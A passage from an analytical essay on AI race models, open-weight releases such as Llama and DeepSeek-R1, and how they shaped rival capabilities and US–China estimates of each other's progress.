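In the private case the winner is the more capable state, and the higher of the two capabilities has density 2*x*/μ². Integrating (1 − *x*/(η + 1)) × 2*x*/μ² from 0 to η + 1 gives

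private risk = (η + 1)²/(3μ²).

This holds when μ is at least η + 1. For a smaller μ, no state is strong enough to take every precaution, and the private risk is 1 − 2μ/(3(η + 1)). With no information, both states choose a safety of μ/(2η), capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for several values.

| Enmity η | Range of capability μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
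| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With μ = 2, seeing each other's progress makes rivals safer if their enmity is below about 0.29 and less safe if it is higher. When progress is public, the risk disappears as enmity approaches zero, because nobody minds losing to a careful leader. When progress is private, a risk of 1/(3μ²), or 0.08 at μ = 2, remains even between near-friends, because each weak state would still rather win than let a rival win that may be even weaker and more careless. Openness therefore helps most in this model when enmity is close to zero.

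The third row shows that when μ doubles, a near-tie becomes half as likely, but two weak states are a quarter as likely to meet. When the range of capabilities is wide enough, near-ties are therefore the main remaining danger, and the public case is more dangerous even at low enmity.

Comparing the two formulas shows that the public case is more dangerous when μ > ((η + 1)² + η²)/(3η), provided that μ is at least η + 1. The journal article has (η + 1)³ instead of (η + 1)², apparently a misprint. With the cube, μ would have to exceed 2.84 at η = 0.9, so the private race would be more dangerous at μ = 2. But the integrals for those values give 0.30 for the private race and 0.38 for the public one, so the square is right.

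The last row of the table uses the same values as the article's main simulation, and the two risks are almost equal, at 0.495 each. In that simulation, public races are more dangerous than private ones just above *m* = 6, but the difference must shrink to almost nothing as *m* becomes very large. For these values, then, the case for secrecy is strongest in fairly decisive races, not perfectly decisive ones. The switch at *m* = 6 is not a general threshold, because it moves with μ and η, and the difference above it need not keep growing.

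Open weights may also let new developers join a race, and Armstrong and his co-authors calculated how extra teams change the risk. With η = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.22 when progress is public, because the top two teams are more likely to be close. When progress is private, it lowers the risk from 0.03 to 0.01, because the best of five teams is seldom weak. Risk is highest in this comparison when progress is visible and there are many competitors, and an open release tends to produce both conditions.

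In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing AI laboratory can also run dangerous experiments. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness count, each state took less care, because it bore the full burden of its precautions while the other side shared the benefit. In the no-information case with η = 0.9, μ = 1.44 and very high *m*, safety falls from 0.80 to 0.44 if winner and loser matter equally. Their simulations for the public case gave a similar result.

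### Wrong beliefs, which the models leave out

In the private case, a state does not know its rival's capability, but it does know the true odds. Its rival is below the middle of the range half the time, and the state expects this, so it cannot hold the kind of mistaken belief that American officials held about Soviet bombers. Emery-Xu and colleagues do mention that overestimating a rival may lead a state to invest too much in speed, and they explain the American missile build-up by a belief that the United States was far behind. But in their model, a state can expect to be behind only because it knows its own capability is low, whereas Washington overestimated Soviet capability.

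We can use the public formula to estimate roughly what correcting a mistake would do. The illustration below, which is not part of any published model, assumes a very decisive race (η = 0.9) and a leader who treats its belief about the gap as fact and chooses a safety level of min(1, believed gap/0.9).

| Leader's mistake | Believed gap | Safety before | True gap | Safety after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
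| Overestimated the rival | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Underestimated the rival | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

A leader that wrongly feared its rival was close relaxes when it learns the truth, and the chance of disaster falls from 0.89 to 0.50. A leader that wrongly felt secure takes fewer precautions when it learns the truth. While it is overconfident and takes every precaution, a laggard that knows the gap is only 0.2 can overtake it by setting its own safety level just below 0.8, and the chance of disaster is about 0.2. After the correction, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.22, which makes it better off but puts everyone else in more danger, as the chance of disaster rises to 0.78.

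The same true information calms one leader and alarms another, as in the cases of the missile gap and Sputnik. An open-weight release by the laggard can by itself produce the case in the table's second row, but it can produce the case in the first row only if the leader also believes that the laggard has nothing better in reserve.

The models also keep capability fixed, so a state can learn about its rival but cannot gain capability from what it learns. This assumption is reasonable for satellite photographs but not for model weights, which a rival can use to improve its own capability. Suppose a leader is 0.6 ahead at η = 0.9 and chooses a safety of 0.67. If it publishes test results that its rival already believed, nothing changes. If it publishes weights and the rival gains 0.3 from them, the gap halves and the leader's safety drops to 0.33. Neither state held a false belief, so misperception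 did not cause this loss. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave such cases to future work, along with voluntary disclosure and spying. One estimate they cite is that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

Both models also assume that both states race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept the models' premise that racers give up some safety for speed, but question whether a state should race at all. They first set out the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of mental work. On that view, mutual restraint gives each side 3 points, mutual racing gives each 2, and a side that races alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so evidence about the rival should not affect the decision.

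Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that picture. They accept that racing may make sense for a state whose opponent is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think a state can influence what its opponent does. On their view, beliefs about the rival's intentions matter a lot, and published weights reveal little about those intentions.

### Frustrated laggards

In the public case above, races are most dangerous when they are nearly tied. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft marked preliminary, found that a close race can also be safer than a lopsided one. The two players in their model always see each other's progress and, unlike the states in the other models, can wait and learn.

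Each player has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. Before that, a player can wait or deploy a version as powerful as its knowledge allows. At level 2 it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries a higher risk of disaster than deploying one step below it. A player loses 1 if there is a disaster, nothing if it wins, and *e* if the other side wins, where *e* is the enmity, between 0 and 1.

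Suppose both players have reached level 2, and both plan to wait until one of them reaches level 3. Each has an even chance of winning safely, so each expects to lose *e*/2. If one deploys the weaker version now, it risks a disaster with a small probability δ₁. With a larger probability, *q*, the attempt ends the race in one way or the other. If the attempt fails harmlessly, the player is back where it started. Its expected loss is δ₁ + (1 − *q*)*e*/2, which is less than *e*/2 whenever *eq* > 2δ₁. With a disaster risk of 1 per cent, the players therefore stop waiting once *eq* exceeds 0.02. This is the lower of two thresholds in the paper's main result, which holds for certain ranges of risk and of the speed of progress:

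- Below 2δ₁, nobody deploys before level 3, and there is no danger.
- Between 2δ₁ and a higher threshold, a laggard at level 1 holds back, but two players at level 2 both deploy, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap.
- Above the higher threshold, the laggard deploys too, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

A capable laggard facing a bitter rival takes a big gamble because it may not get another chance. In one worked example, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge causes a disaster 11 per cent of the time, and deploying one step below it does so 1 per cent of the time. A laggard that catches up chooses the smaller risk because it can then get the same performance that way. The paper compares this to a foot race. Level runners are unlikely to cheat if they would probably be caught, and a runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, but one who is just far enough behind may see cheating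 as the only way to win.

The evidence an open-weight release provides cannot alter the position of players who already see each other's progress, but the know-how it spreads can move a laggard up a level. When enmity is high, this may make a capable laggard less desperate, but it may also turn a laggard that had given up into a contender. Stafford and colleagues make both points about a world in which secrets are hard to keep. They add that a leader who expects to lose its advantage soon has a reason to use it quickly.

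Sharing safety research can backfire in this model as well. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, players always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, they hold back while one is behind and deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would lead them to deploy the most powerful version, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Safety research no longer backfires once the technology is safe enough that players would deploy it anyway, and it is less likely to backfire at high enmity, when they are already deploying it.

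The models reach different conclusions about near-ties because they differ in what a developer can do besides cutting corners on safety. In the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, there is one contest, and a state that spends more on safety performs worse in it. Stafford's players can wait for knowledge that makes the same performance safer, so drawing level gives them a better option than cutting corners. Whether news of a close AI race is dangerous thus depends partly on whether a few more months of work would make the systems safer, and whether the developers believe they have those months.

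### A laboratory race in 2026

People may not behave as equilibrium models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid online volunteers to race in pairs. Each volunteer played a company developing a technology. In every round they chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points each round, whatever the other player chose. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 to the other's 0.6.

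Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Only the winner faced this risk, whereas disasters in the formal models were shared.

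The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People in the 90 per cent group were no more careful than those in the 60 per cent group, and both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. A separate gambling task, meant to measure each person's taste for risk, did not predict who would choose Unsafe. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. One figure caption reverses this difference, but the paper's summary statistics are clear.

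The finding in the title came from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. Among players who had both chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. The evidence for this is thin, because the result is only just statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.048) and is not significant without that adjustment (*p* = 0.113).

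The effect of a lead also depended on the player's previous choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate changes sign, and a lead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler analysis without interaction terms also shows a weak association between being ahead and choosing Unsafe, but that could be because Unsafe choices are how people get ahead. The data are compatible with the frustrated laggard of the formal models but are poor evidence for it.

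The evidence for imitation was stronger. In the main analysis, players whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next (*p* ≤ 0.002). In the preregistered analysis, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players using four simple strategies, two of which copy the opponent's last move. The simulation came closest to the typical share of Unsafe choices in the three groups when players almost ignored earnings in deciding which strategies to copy, and picked a strategy at random 5 per cent of the time. In the same reduced game, starting Safe and then copying the opponent is the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, but the volunteers still chose Unsafe more often than not.

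The experiment cannot show whether seeing a rival's progress makes people more or less careful, because the screen showed every player both sides' last choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress in every round. A test would need a second set of pairs playing the same game without that display. The researchers also warn that they cannot treat the link between one player's choice and the other's as cause and effect, because both depend on what happened earlier in the race.

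If the imitation is real, it matters what a rival can observe. The volunteers saw both how careful their opponents were and how far ahead they were, and they responded more reliably to their opponents' carelessness than to their lead. An engineer who downloads a rival's weights can measure the model's performance and probe its safeguards, but cannot see which tests the developer skipped to finish sooner.

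## 2016 to 2024: early arguments over openness, and what rivals took from Llama

The race models treat each developer's capability as fixed, so they leave out what a rival can build from a published model. Bostrom took up that subject in 2016, in his paper on openness, published in a journal the following year. At the time, companies published papers and code, but hardly anyone had a finished model that a foreign army would have wanted. From 2023, the American company Meta released such models in its Llama series, and Chinese companies, universities and military researchers used them.

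### Bostrom's kinds of openness

By default, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expects it to make the last stage of an AI race more closely contested, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. More groups can then build systems close to the best, which makes it harder for all of them to agree on restraint.

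A formula in his notes, which he calls too simple to be realistic, shows how publication helps small groups. If building an advanced AI takes three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one within a year, she has a one in a thousand chance (0.1³) of finding all three. A team of ten has a 65 per cent chance of finding each idea and a 28 per cent chance of finding all three, which makes it 276 times as likely to succeed. If others have already published two of the ideas, the team is only 6.5 times as likely as she is to find the last one. Publication therefore helps small latecomers when ideas are scarce, but it favours whoever owns the most machines when computing power is scarce.

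Openness about capabilities, even without the code, lets outsiders know what AI can do now and how soon to expect more, so they can prepare and fund safety research when it is needed. It could also help a government see when to take over a leading project, whereas publishing code makes a takeover harder by spreading the work across many countries. Bostrom thinks wider foresight is probably good on balance, though it can also worsen a race. He expects some developers to show their results only to audiences they consider constructive.

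Bostrom also thinks openness could reduce the pressure to race. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even if somebody else builds it first have less reason to put speed before safety. In the terms of the race models, their enmity is lower. But they must believe that the sharing will continue. A project could publish freely while that does little harm, then stop at the critical stage. This would avoid most of the long-term danger, but it would also undermine the promise to share. "If a policy of openness is reversible," he writes, "it cannot serve as a credible commitment".

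OpenAI's history supports Bostrom's argument. He described the new organisation as having openness built into its brand, but it held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for 264 days in 2019 and later kept the models behind ChatGPT closed. A developer cannot undo a release, because copies survive, but it can stop releasing models at any time. A Chinese laboratory can keep a Llama model indefinitely without knowing whether Meta will publish the next one.

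Bostrom's list of things to be open about has no separate entry for trained weights, and releasing them undermines part of his forecast. He expected computing power to matter more in an open race because a rival who receives only code and ideas must still train the model. Weights already contain the result of that training. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observes that open models may therefore weaken American controls on chip exports to China, since adapting a finished model takes far less computing power than making one. CSET does not claim to know how much foreign developers gain from American releases.

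### What a rival gains from weights

Meta offered the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within days. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence for commercial use, and in July 2024 Meta published the much larger Llama 3.1. A rival can use such weights in several ways, and gains more capability from some than from others.

The most direct way to build on an open model is to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small set of special examples. In an early case, *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) added 20,000 Chinese tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes, to Llama's vocabulary. It then used a method called LoRA, which saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra numbers beside them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or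 about 16.8 million numbers, a typical LoRA adds two tables of 4,096 by 8, or 65,536 numbers in total, which is 0.4 per cent as many. *CLEVA* (2023), a comparison of Chinese-language models, also lists Chinese-Vicuna, another model fine-tuned from Llama. These developers got nearly all of their models' general ability from Meta.

A developer can instead copy the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, and train new weights from scratch. The Chinese company Baichuan did this with Llama's architecture, according to *CLEVA*. Copying it saves design work and lets the new model run in software already written for Llama. The developer still has to gather the data, buy the computing power and run the training.

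A rival can also use the weights for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. With the weights, it can generate as many examples as its computers allow, and no provider can close its account. It can also read the probability that the model assigns to every possible next token, which carries more information than the finished text. A rival can distill a closed model too, but it gets less information and the provider can interfere. The one sign of distillation that Just Security reported in 2024 concerned a closed model: Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes identified itself as Claude, from the American company Anthropic. This is weak evidence, since a model could also pick up such phrases from text on the internet.

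Developers often release a model's weights with a technical paper explaining how they trained it. Llama 2's paper was incomplete. According to EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, Meta gave no useful details of the training data, which the group considers the main difference between language models. Meta also withheld its training code. A developer can publish the weights or the training method without the other, so the two should be assessed separately. DeepSeek published much more of its method with R1 in January 2025 than Meta had with Llama 2, and others soon copied it.

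Finally, a release proves that a result is possible. Meta reported that the first Llama with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 on most tests, and anyone with the weights could check. A rival who had doubted small models could now spend money on them with more confidence. This gain is entirely capability evidence. ChatGPT had a similar effect without published weights, but Llama's users, unlike ChatGPT's, could see how large the model was, which made it easier to estimate what a comparable model would cost to run.

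### Yi and the two renamed tensors

In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI, founded by the AI researcher and investor Kai-Fu Lee, released a model called Yi-34B. A developer on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, noticed that it had the same structure as Llama except for the names of two tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights. TechNode (2023) reported the finding and the company's response that Yi drew on the best public results in the industry. 01.AI also admitted an "oversight" over the names, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*. The developer who noticed the match was untroubled, saying that open-source developers often share architectures and that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data.

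The New York Times was harsher in February 2024, writing that some of Yi's technology came from Llama and that 01.AI had built on it by training the system with new data. EleutherAI replied that the newspaper had misread a discussion on Hugging Face, which was about a request to rename two components so that software written for Llama would also run Yi. The main differences between Llama 2's architecture and the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all language models, were already in the scientific literature, and Meta had invented none of them. One, a method of tracking word positions, came from the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology in 2021, and others came from Google.

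01.AI says in *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, its guide to the Yi models, that it used Llama's architecture but not its weights, and built its own data sets, training software and computing infrastructure. It trained the models on three trillion tokens. It also thanks the Llama community for reducing the work of building from scratch and for tools that Yi could share.

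01.AI gained time and compatibility from Llama's design, but probably little capability. The company had a commercial reason to play down how much it had borrowed, and EleutherAI favours open models, but their explanation fits the published architecture, which anybody can inspect. Yi also seems to be more than a lightly altered Llama, since by 01.AI's account Yi-34B ranked above the 70-billion-parameter Llama on several public tests in November 2023. It is unknown how many weeks of engineering the borrowed design saved.

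### ChatBIT

Military use became public a year later, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The article described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2 but give the release date of the first Llama, which was the model used, according to Just Security.

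The six researchers built ChatBIT from Llama's actual weights, so the transfer was real, but its military value is much less clear. They reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as ChatGPT-4, without explaining how they measured this or whether anyone had put the tool into service. Reuters could not confirm its abilities. The researchers trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used to train other models. Her comparison is a little unfair, since Llama already had its general training and fine-tuning normally uses a small set of examples. Still, 100,000 records could hardly have taught a small model to plan a campaign.

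Pomfret and Pang found other uses of Llama. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air. Another paper described a police tool for processing large amounts of data. Meta's terms forbid military use and espionage, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised, but it had little means to enforce the ban. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also describes enforcement as a challenge after models are released.

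American contractors also built on Llama. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) discusses ChatBIT alongside Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law. The paper adds that later versions of ChatBIT might use Qwen, since China now had capable models of its own. If so, Llama gave the PLA's researchers a convenient base for one project, and losing access to it would have set them back little.

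### Would China have obtained closed models anyway?

Meta had answered its critics before ChatBIT became news. In an open letter released with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that closing American models would not keep them from China. He wrote that spies could steal the weights, which fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies were poorly protected. Closed models, he argued, would therefore be available to a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without.

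This is a forecast of what spies could do, and it is hard to check. Model weights do leak, as the first Llama's did, though Meta had given that model to many outsiders. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown, agreed that Washington could not keep China out of "the cookie jar", but he cited collaboration between Chinese and American scientists rather than theft. The researchers who built ChatBIT used an old, small open model, which might suggest that they could not get better American ones, but might equally reflect that researchers seldom publish papers about stolen software.

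The evidence from Yi and Qwen supports Zuckerberg's conclusion for a different reason. By 2024 Chinese developers could build usable models themselves, so a rival who lacked Llama could use a domestic model without stealing anything. But his conclusion doesn't account for the time this takes, and withholding a model is useful mostly because it delays rivals.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models that delay mathematically. A laboratory has an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and can keep it under control, show it to chosen defenders before a public release, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. If it withholds the model, state agencies and other sophisticated adversaries look for a substitute through theft, distillation, a foreign release or their own research. Ordinary defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software,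 look for one too. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of having one by time *t* is 1 − exp(−λ*t*). A public release raises that chance to 100 per cent, an increase of exp(−λ*t*). The table applies this formula after one year.

| Group | Rate λ | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adversary | 0.2 | 18% | 82% |
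| Adversary in Commey's baseline | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Very fast adversary | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| Defenders in Commey's baseline | 0.7 | 50% | 50% |
| Casual criminals | close to 0 | close to 0% | close to 100% |

Zuckerberg's claim in effect puts China in the third row. If China belongs in the first, a release speeds it up a great deal. In the baseline, withholding a model delays defenders more than adversaries, because adversaries are better at finding substitutes. This does not settle whether to publish, because nobody can recall a release, and it also arms casual criminals, who have almost no other source.

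Commey weighs all the benefits and harms for society. Publication becomes more attractive as adversaries find substitutes faster. In a simplified version of the analysis, there is at most one rate of finding substitutes above which publication is better than control. There may be no such rate, because serious misuse by casual criminals can make control better however fast adversaries are. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not change that state's capability, so it makes sense only if the misuse and permanent damage it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

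Showing the model to chosen defenders first helps if they can put protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. With defenders deploying at a rate μ and a head start of τ years, the chance of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversary's rate. In Commey's baseline μ is 2.5 and the best head start is 1.72 years, which gives a chance of about 72 per cent. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5), a fast adversary (λ = 4) and one year, it is 11 per cent. The head start beats immediate release with safeguards only narrowly in the baseline.

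Commey then varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, control in 18.3 per cent and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not the odds that a policy is right. Control was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 per cent when he widened them. He stresses that nobody has measured the rates for real adversaries or defenders.

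Commey assumes that the time a rival needs to find a substitute does not depend on what other groups do, which fits the Llama cases badly. 01.AI credits the Llama community with saving it work, so Meta's earlier releases probably helped Chinese developers produce substitutes for its later ones. If so, Zuckerberg's argument was truer in 2024 partly because Meta had already released Llama in 2023. A company's releases can help create the substitutes it cites to justify later releases.

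### Why a trailing developer publishes

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats a company's decision to give its model away as a move in a race that only one player can win. Each player starts with some progress. Publishing brings the owner further progress through bug fixes, improvements by outsiders and a reputation that attracts staff, but it also helps each competitor progress. A player cares only about its distance from its strongest competitor, so it publishes if its own gain exceeds the rise in the strongest competitor's position.

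Mladenovic and her co-authors conclude that developers far behind have the most reason to publish, since a leader learns little from them. Suppose three developers stand at 10, 7 and 6. If the last one publishes, it gains 1, the leader gains 0.5 and the middle developer gains 2. The positions become 10.5, 9 and 7, and the publisher benefits because it now trails the leader by 3.5 instead of 4. If the leader publishes instead, gaining 1 and giving 2 to each of the others, the positions become 11, 9 and 8. Its lead shrinks from 3 to 2, so it stays closed.

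They also allow partial openness, such as releasing weights without training data. Suppose the leader is 3 ahead of the second-placed developer and 4 ahead of the third, and that publishing everything would add 1 to the leader, 0.5 to the second and 3 to the third. Helping the third doesn't reduce the leader's lead over its nearest rival until the third draws level with the second, which happens when the leader is 40 per cent open. The leader is then 3.2 ahead of both, compared with 3 if it publishes nothing and 2 if it publishes everything. A stable set of choices always exists when partial openness is possible. When each player must be fully open or fully closed, deciding whether there is a stable outcome other than universal secrecy is computationally hard for large numbers of players.

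The model may explain why Meta disagreed with McCaul and other American critics. Meta was behind OpenAI in 2023, and on the model's assumptions it lost nothing by helping competitors who were no threat to the leader. In the first example, the publisher ends up 2 behind the middle developer instead of 1, but is no worse off. An American official would mind very much if that middle developer were Chinese, but the model cannot represent that concern because none of its players prefer one competitor to another.

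The model by Mladenovic and colleagues also assumes that every player knows where the others stand and what each would gain from a release. The paper leaves uncertainty about those gains, and the effect of public promises, for later work. A developer in the model can publish to catch up but not to correct a rival's mistaken belief.

### Did Llama change Chinese estimates of American strength?

None of the accounts of Llama's spread discussed here reports a Chinese official or analyst changing an estimate of American AI because of it. This is only weak evidence that no estimates changed, because the accounts are about who used the weights, and government assessments would rarely be public. There is still no support for the claim that American openness calmed or alarmed anyone in Beijing before 2025.

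Llama was also a poor guide to American strength, because the leading American models were closed. The ChatBIT paper measured its tool against models that it compared with ChatGPT-4, and 01.AI boasted of a ranking just behind a GPT-4 model. Both used a closed American system as the standard, even though they could have examined Llama in detail. To test the leading models, Chinese analysts needed access to services such as OpenAI's, which the company had begun to block in China, according to Just Security.

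CSET came close to the hopeful view when it suggested that an open ecosystem promoted by the United States might give all states a common, more transparent baseline for assessing AI. Such a baseline could help governments agree on the technology's risks by showing how it behaves, but it would not show how far ahead the United States was. And if Zuckerberg was right that China would get the closed models anyway, it could have tested those too, and Llama would have added little to what Beijing knew.

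The clearer case of misperception is American. Readers of the New York Times article about Yi, published eleven months before DeepSeek released R1, could easily conclude that Chinese developers depended on American models and would fall behind without them. EleutherAI's correction, which reached far fewer people, showed that 01.AI had solved the expensive problems of data and training itself. Officials who believed the article would have overestimated what a ban on open releases could achieve and underestimated what a Chinese laboratory could do on its own.

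## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and American estimates of China

Before 2025, public estimates tended to put China two to three years behind the United States in AI. DeepSeek then published two models that anyone could test, and the gap turned out to be less than a year. This alarmed American officials and investors. Many people also misread the reported training cost of about $5.6 million, so some of them went from underestimating Chinese developers to overestimating them.

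### "A couple of years"

Eric Schmidt said in October 2023 that China was "a couple years behind" because it had come late to AI, lacked enough Chinese text to train on and had just lost access to the best chips. He still predicted that "they're going to win" (Harvard Gazette, 2023). Two months later Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, told a defence forum in California that "We're a couple of years ahead of China" and promised not to let China catch up (Breaking Defense, 2023). She was asking Congress for money to enforce controls on chip exports, so she had reason to describe the lead as real but at risk. In The Washington Times's (2023) version, the remark follows a boast about semiconductor design, so she may have meant chips more than models.

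Chinese insiders agreed that China trailed the United States. In March 2024, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reportedly warned Premier Li Qiang that the country was falling far behind, according to GZERO Media's *China worries about falling behind on AI*. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in a podcast on 3 April that Chinese companies were "probably two years" behind (Le 2024; TechNode 2024), and he partly blamed American chip controls (TechNode 2024). By May, Schmidt had raised his estimate to two or three years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*.

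Both sides gave similar figures, so American arrogance can't be the whole explanation. But the Chinese speakers had reasons to sound weak. Researchers who want government support benefit from describing a crisis, and a company that wants foreign chips benefits from describing the harm of not having them. Fearon distrusts announcements because of such motives, though here they would have led the Chinese side to understate its strength.

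Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has since compared the scores of released models. On its index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than fourteen. By that measure, an estimate of two years was always too long. However, the index cannot include models that American companies did not release. Tsai or Raimondo may also have been referring to the whole industry, including its chips and engineers, rather than the test scores of one model.

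Schmidt changed his mind before R1 came out. In a Bloomberg interview, quoted without a date in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong". He said Chinese companies had released rivals to the best American models in the previous few weeks, "which I never thought would be possible". 5enses (2025), a local magazine, reports that he changed his mind during a round of interviews about his new book, because of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and an R1 model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek had not yet released the full R1, but it had offered a preview as an online service in November 2024.

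### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released the weights of V3, a general-purpose model, along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because much of the network consists of specialised parts, called experts, and the model sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and claimed performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

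The report also mentions that V3 had learned some of its reasoning from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models". A careful reader in December could therefore tell that DeepSeek had trained something stronger than V3, which developers do not usually reveal when they publish a model.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1-preview the previous September, but o1, unlike R1, hid its working from users. DeepSeek explained its method, which is fairly simple, in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

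DeepSeek started from V3 as it stood before any training in how to answer users, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. The model wrote sixteen answers to each question. Each answer earned a reward for being correct and another for following a set format. The training program then scored every answer against the others in its group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

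Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and limits the size of each adjustment. If all sixteen are wrong, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing about the right answer. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some hard questions right.

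DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its earlier model V3 by reinforcement learning (training by reward), without human-written solutions. Over 10,400 rounds, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made the final R1 using a few thousand example solutions, more reinforcement learning and about 800,000 selected examples.

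R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, where o1 scored 79.2. o1 was ahead on graduate-level science questions, by 75.7 to 71.5, and far ahead on short questions of fact, by 47.0 to 30.1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own publications because its engineers found o1 difficult to reach from mainland China, whereas anyone in America could run R1. On 24 January R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers.

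DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from Meta's Llama series, on the 800,000 examples. These distilled models had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and the smallest could run on an ordinary laptop.

| Item | What outsiders could check | Belief it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| V3 weights | Size and performance | Chinese developers are two years behind |
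| V3 report | The design, and part of the cost | Chip controls keep Chinese developers far from the frontier |
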